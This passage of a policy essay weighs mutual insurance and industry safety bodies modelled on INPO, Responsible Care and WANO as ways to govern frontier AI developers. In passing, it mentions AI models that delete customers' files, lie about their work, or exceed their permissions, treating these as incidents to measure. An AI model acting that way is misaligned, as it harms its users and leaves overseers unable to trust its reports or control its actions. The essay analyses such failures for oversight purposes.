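An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that this could reduce catastrophic risks from frontier AI, where developers race for market share and may be unable to pay for the damage they cause. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

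Trout prefers a mutual insurer, owned by its customers, that would cover a few leading developers for the catastrophic losses that ordinary policies exclude. Because the developers would share one another's losses, they would want the insurer to inspect their competitors strictly. It could do so without revealing one member's secrets to another.

The price of insurance affects whether a developer invests in safety testing. In the earlier example of shared liability, a developer skipped $50 million of testing that would have halved a 2% chance of a $10 billion accident, because it bore only a fifth of the damages. If a mutual instead charged each developer a premium equal to its own expected damage, the testing would cut this developer's premium from $200 million to $100 million, which more than covers the cost of the testing.

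This works only if the insurer can tell a 2% risk from a 1% risk. Nuclear insurers can learn from decades of shutdowns and equipment failures, and from INPO's inspections. An AI insurer would have to rely on tests, near misses and expert judgement, and two careful experts' estimates might differ by a factor of ten. Insurers have sometimes charged too little to win customers, or accepted completed checklists in place of real improvements. A single mutual would have no rival insurer to undercut, but its owners might agree to keep everyone's premiums low.

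Trout does not expect such an insurer to appear by itself, so he wants a law that requires developers to buy this cover and bars each from buying it from an insurer that it alone owns. But even with such a law, insurance can restrain a company only for losses that somebody could pay. It would be more useful against a costly cyberattack than against a disaster that killed everyone and left no insurer to pay.

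### How closely AI developers resemble these companies

In 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies, and state officials set their prices, so a utility in Georgia lost no customers by helping one in Illinois run its reactor better. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, by contrast, sell similar products to the same customers, and each spends heavily to stay ahead.

A safety body can still work when its members compete. Roughly half of American reactors later moved into competitive markets, and INPO continued its work throughout. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety at those plants did not get worse after the change, and by some measures may have improved. One reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. Jeff Place of INPO told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. At that price, the seven shutdowns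 a year typical in the early 1980s would cost a plant $70 million annually.

Whether safety helps or hurts each company's sales is therefore a more useful question than how fiercely companies compete. A developer whose model deletes a customer's files or lies about its work will lose business, so it has good reason to accept its rivals' advice on preventing this. It gains much less from stopping strangers from misusing the model, and it may lose a lot by delaying a powerful model that works well. If AI follows the pattern of Responsible Care, an industry body without penalties will do more to prevent failures that embarrass its members than harm to outsiders.

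INPO's use of inspectors from other utilities would also be hard to copy. An engineer from one utility can examine another's reactor maintenance records without learning much that would help win its customers, but a Google engineer who examined Anthropic's training methods would learn some of its most valuable secrets. An AI body would need permanent staff who do not return to a competitor soon after an inspection, and it would have to work harder than INPO to keep their knowledge up to date.

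Emergency shutdowns were frequent in the early 1980s and usually harmless, so utilities could count them to track improvement without waiting for another meltdown. Chemical companies had to report their emissions to a public register whether or not they had joined Responsible Care. King and Lenox needed that register to discover that members were doing no better than other companies. AI has no equivalent data. Developers define incidents in different ways, and the most careful ones may report the most incidents.

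If the Standards Authority begins work in 2027, somebody should start collecting comparable figures before then from companies that plan to join and companies that don't. Useful figures would include how often models exceed their permissions, how long the company takes to notice, and how many of these cases outsiders discover first. The government would have to require the figures from companies that do not join. Without them, people may still be arguing in ten years about whether the Authority worked, as they do about INPO.

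The developers share a reputation to some extent. The American government's restrictions on Anthropic's models in June soon spread to OpenAI, and many opponents of data centres object to AI in general. But AI companies also advertise themselves as safer than their competitors. If an accident at one company mainly sends its customers to the others, they will have less reason to help one another than the nuclear utilities did. Trout expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage the whole industry's reputation. The Hugging Face break-in did not have that effect, perhaps because nobody was hurt.

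American law also gives an AI body much less support than the NRC gives INPO. The NRC licenses every commercial reactor, keeps inspectors at the plants and can order a shutdown under rules that the owners know in advance. The government based its June order against Anthropic on export controls, which were not designed for judging whether a model was safe. An AI body could threaten to report a careless member to the authorities, but neither the body nor the member could predict what the authorities would do.

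The nuclear industry has partly overcome the difficulty of cooperating with rivals outside American law. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, Soviet and Western operators formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which carries out reviews much like INPO's and now includes Chinese operators. Members all had reason to fear one another's accidents. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan led Germany to close all its reactors, although no German company had done anything wrong. The association is an encouraging precedent for exchanging safety warnings with Chinese AI developers.

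The precedent is weaker for anything stricter. Fukushima's operator belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which had no power to make it build a higher sea wall. In the chemical industry, the Responsible Care code varied between countries. *Voluntary Codes*, a Canadian collection of case studies, notes that many national chemical associations did not make the code a condition of membership, and that some programmes were less rigorous than Canada's. AI safety bodies that share a name could likewise be strict in one country and lax in another.

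A badly run reactor also stays where it is, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model from a company that belongs to no safety body. GIFCT has faced this problem since it began. Its members can agree within minutes that a video is dangerous, but people can still watch it on sites that have not joined. A warning about a dangerous open-weight model would help members prepare for attacks that use it, but they could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

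Timing may be the largest difference between these industries and frontier AI. More than twenty years passed between Bhopal and compulsory certification under Responsible Care, and INPO took most of the 1980s to build its influence over utilities. Both industries used technology that changed slowly, so a lesson from one plant was still useful at another ten years later. If an AI body took two years to agree on a test, its members might by then have stopped making the models the test was designed for.
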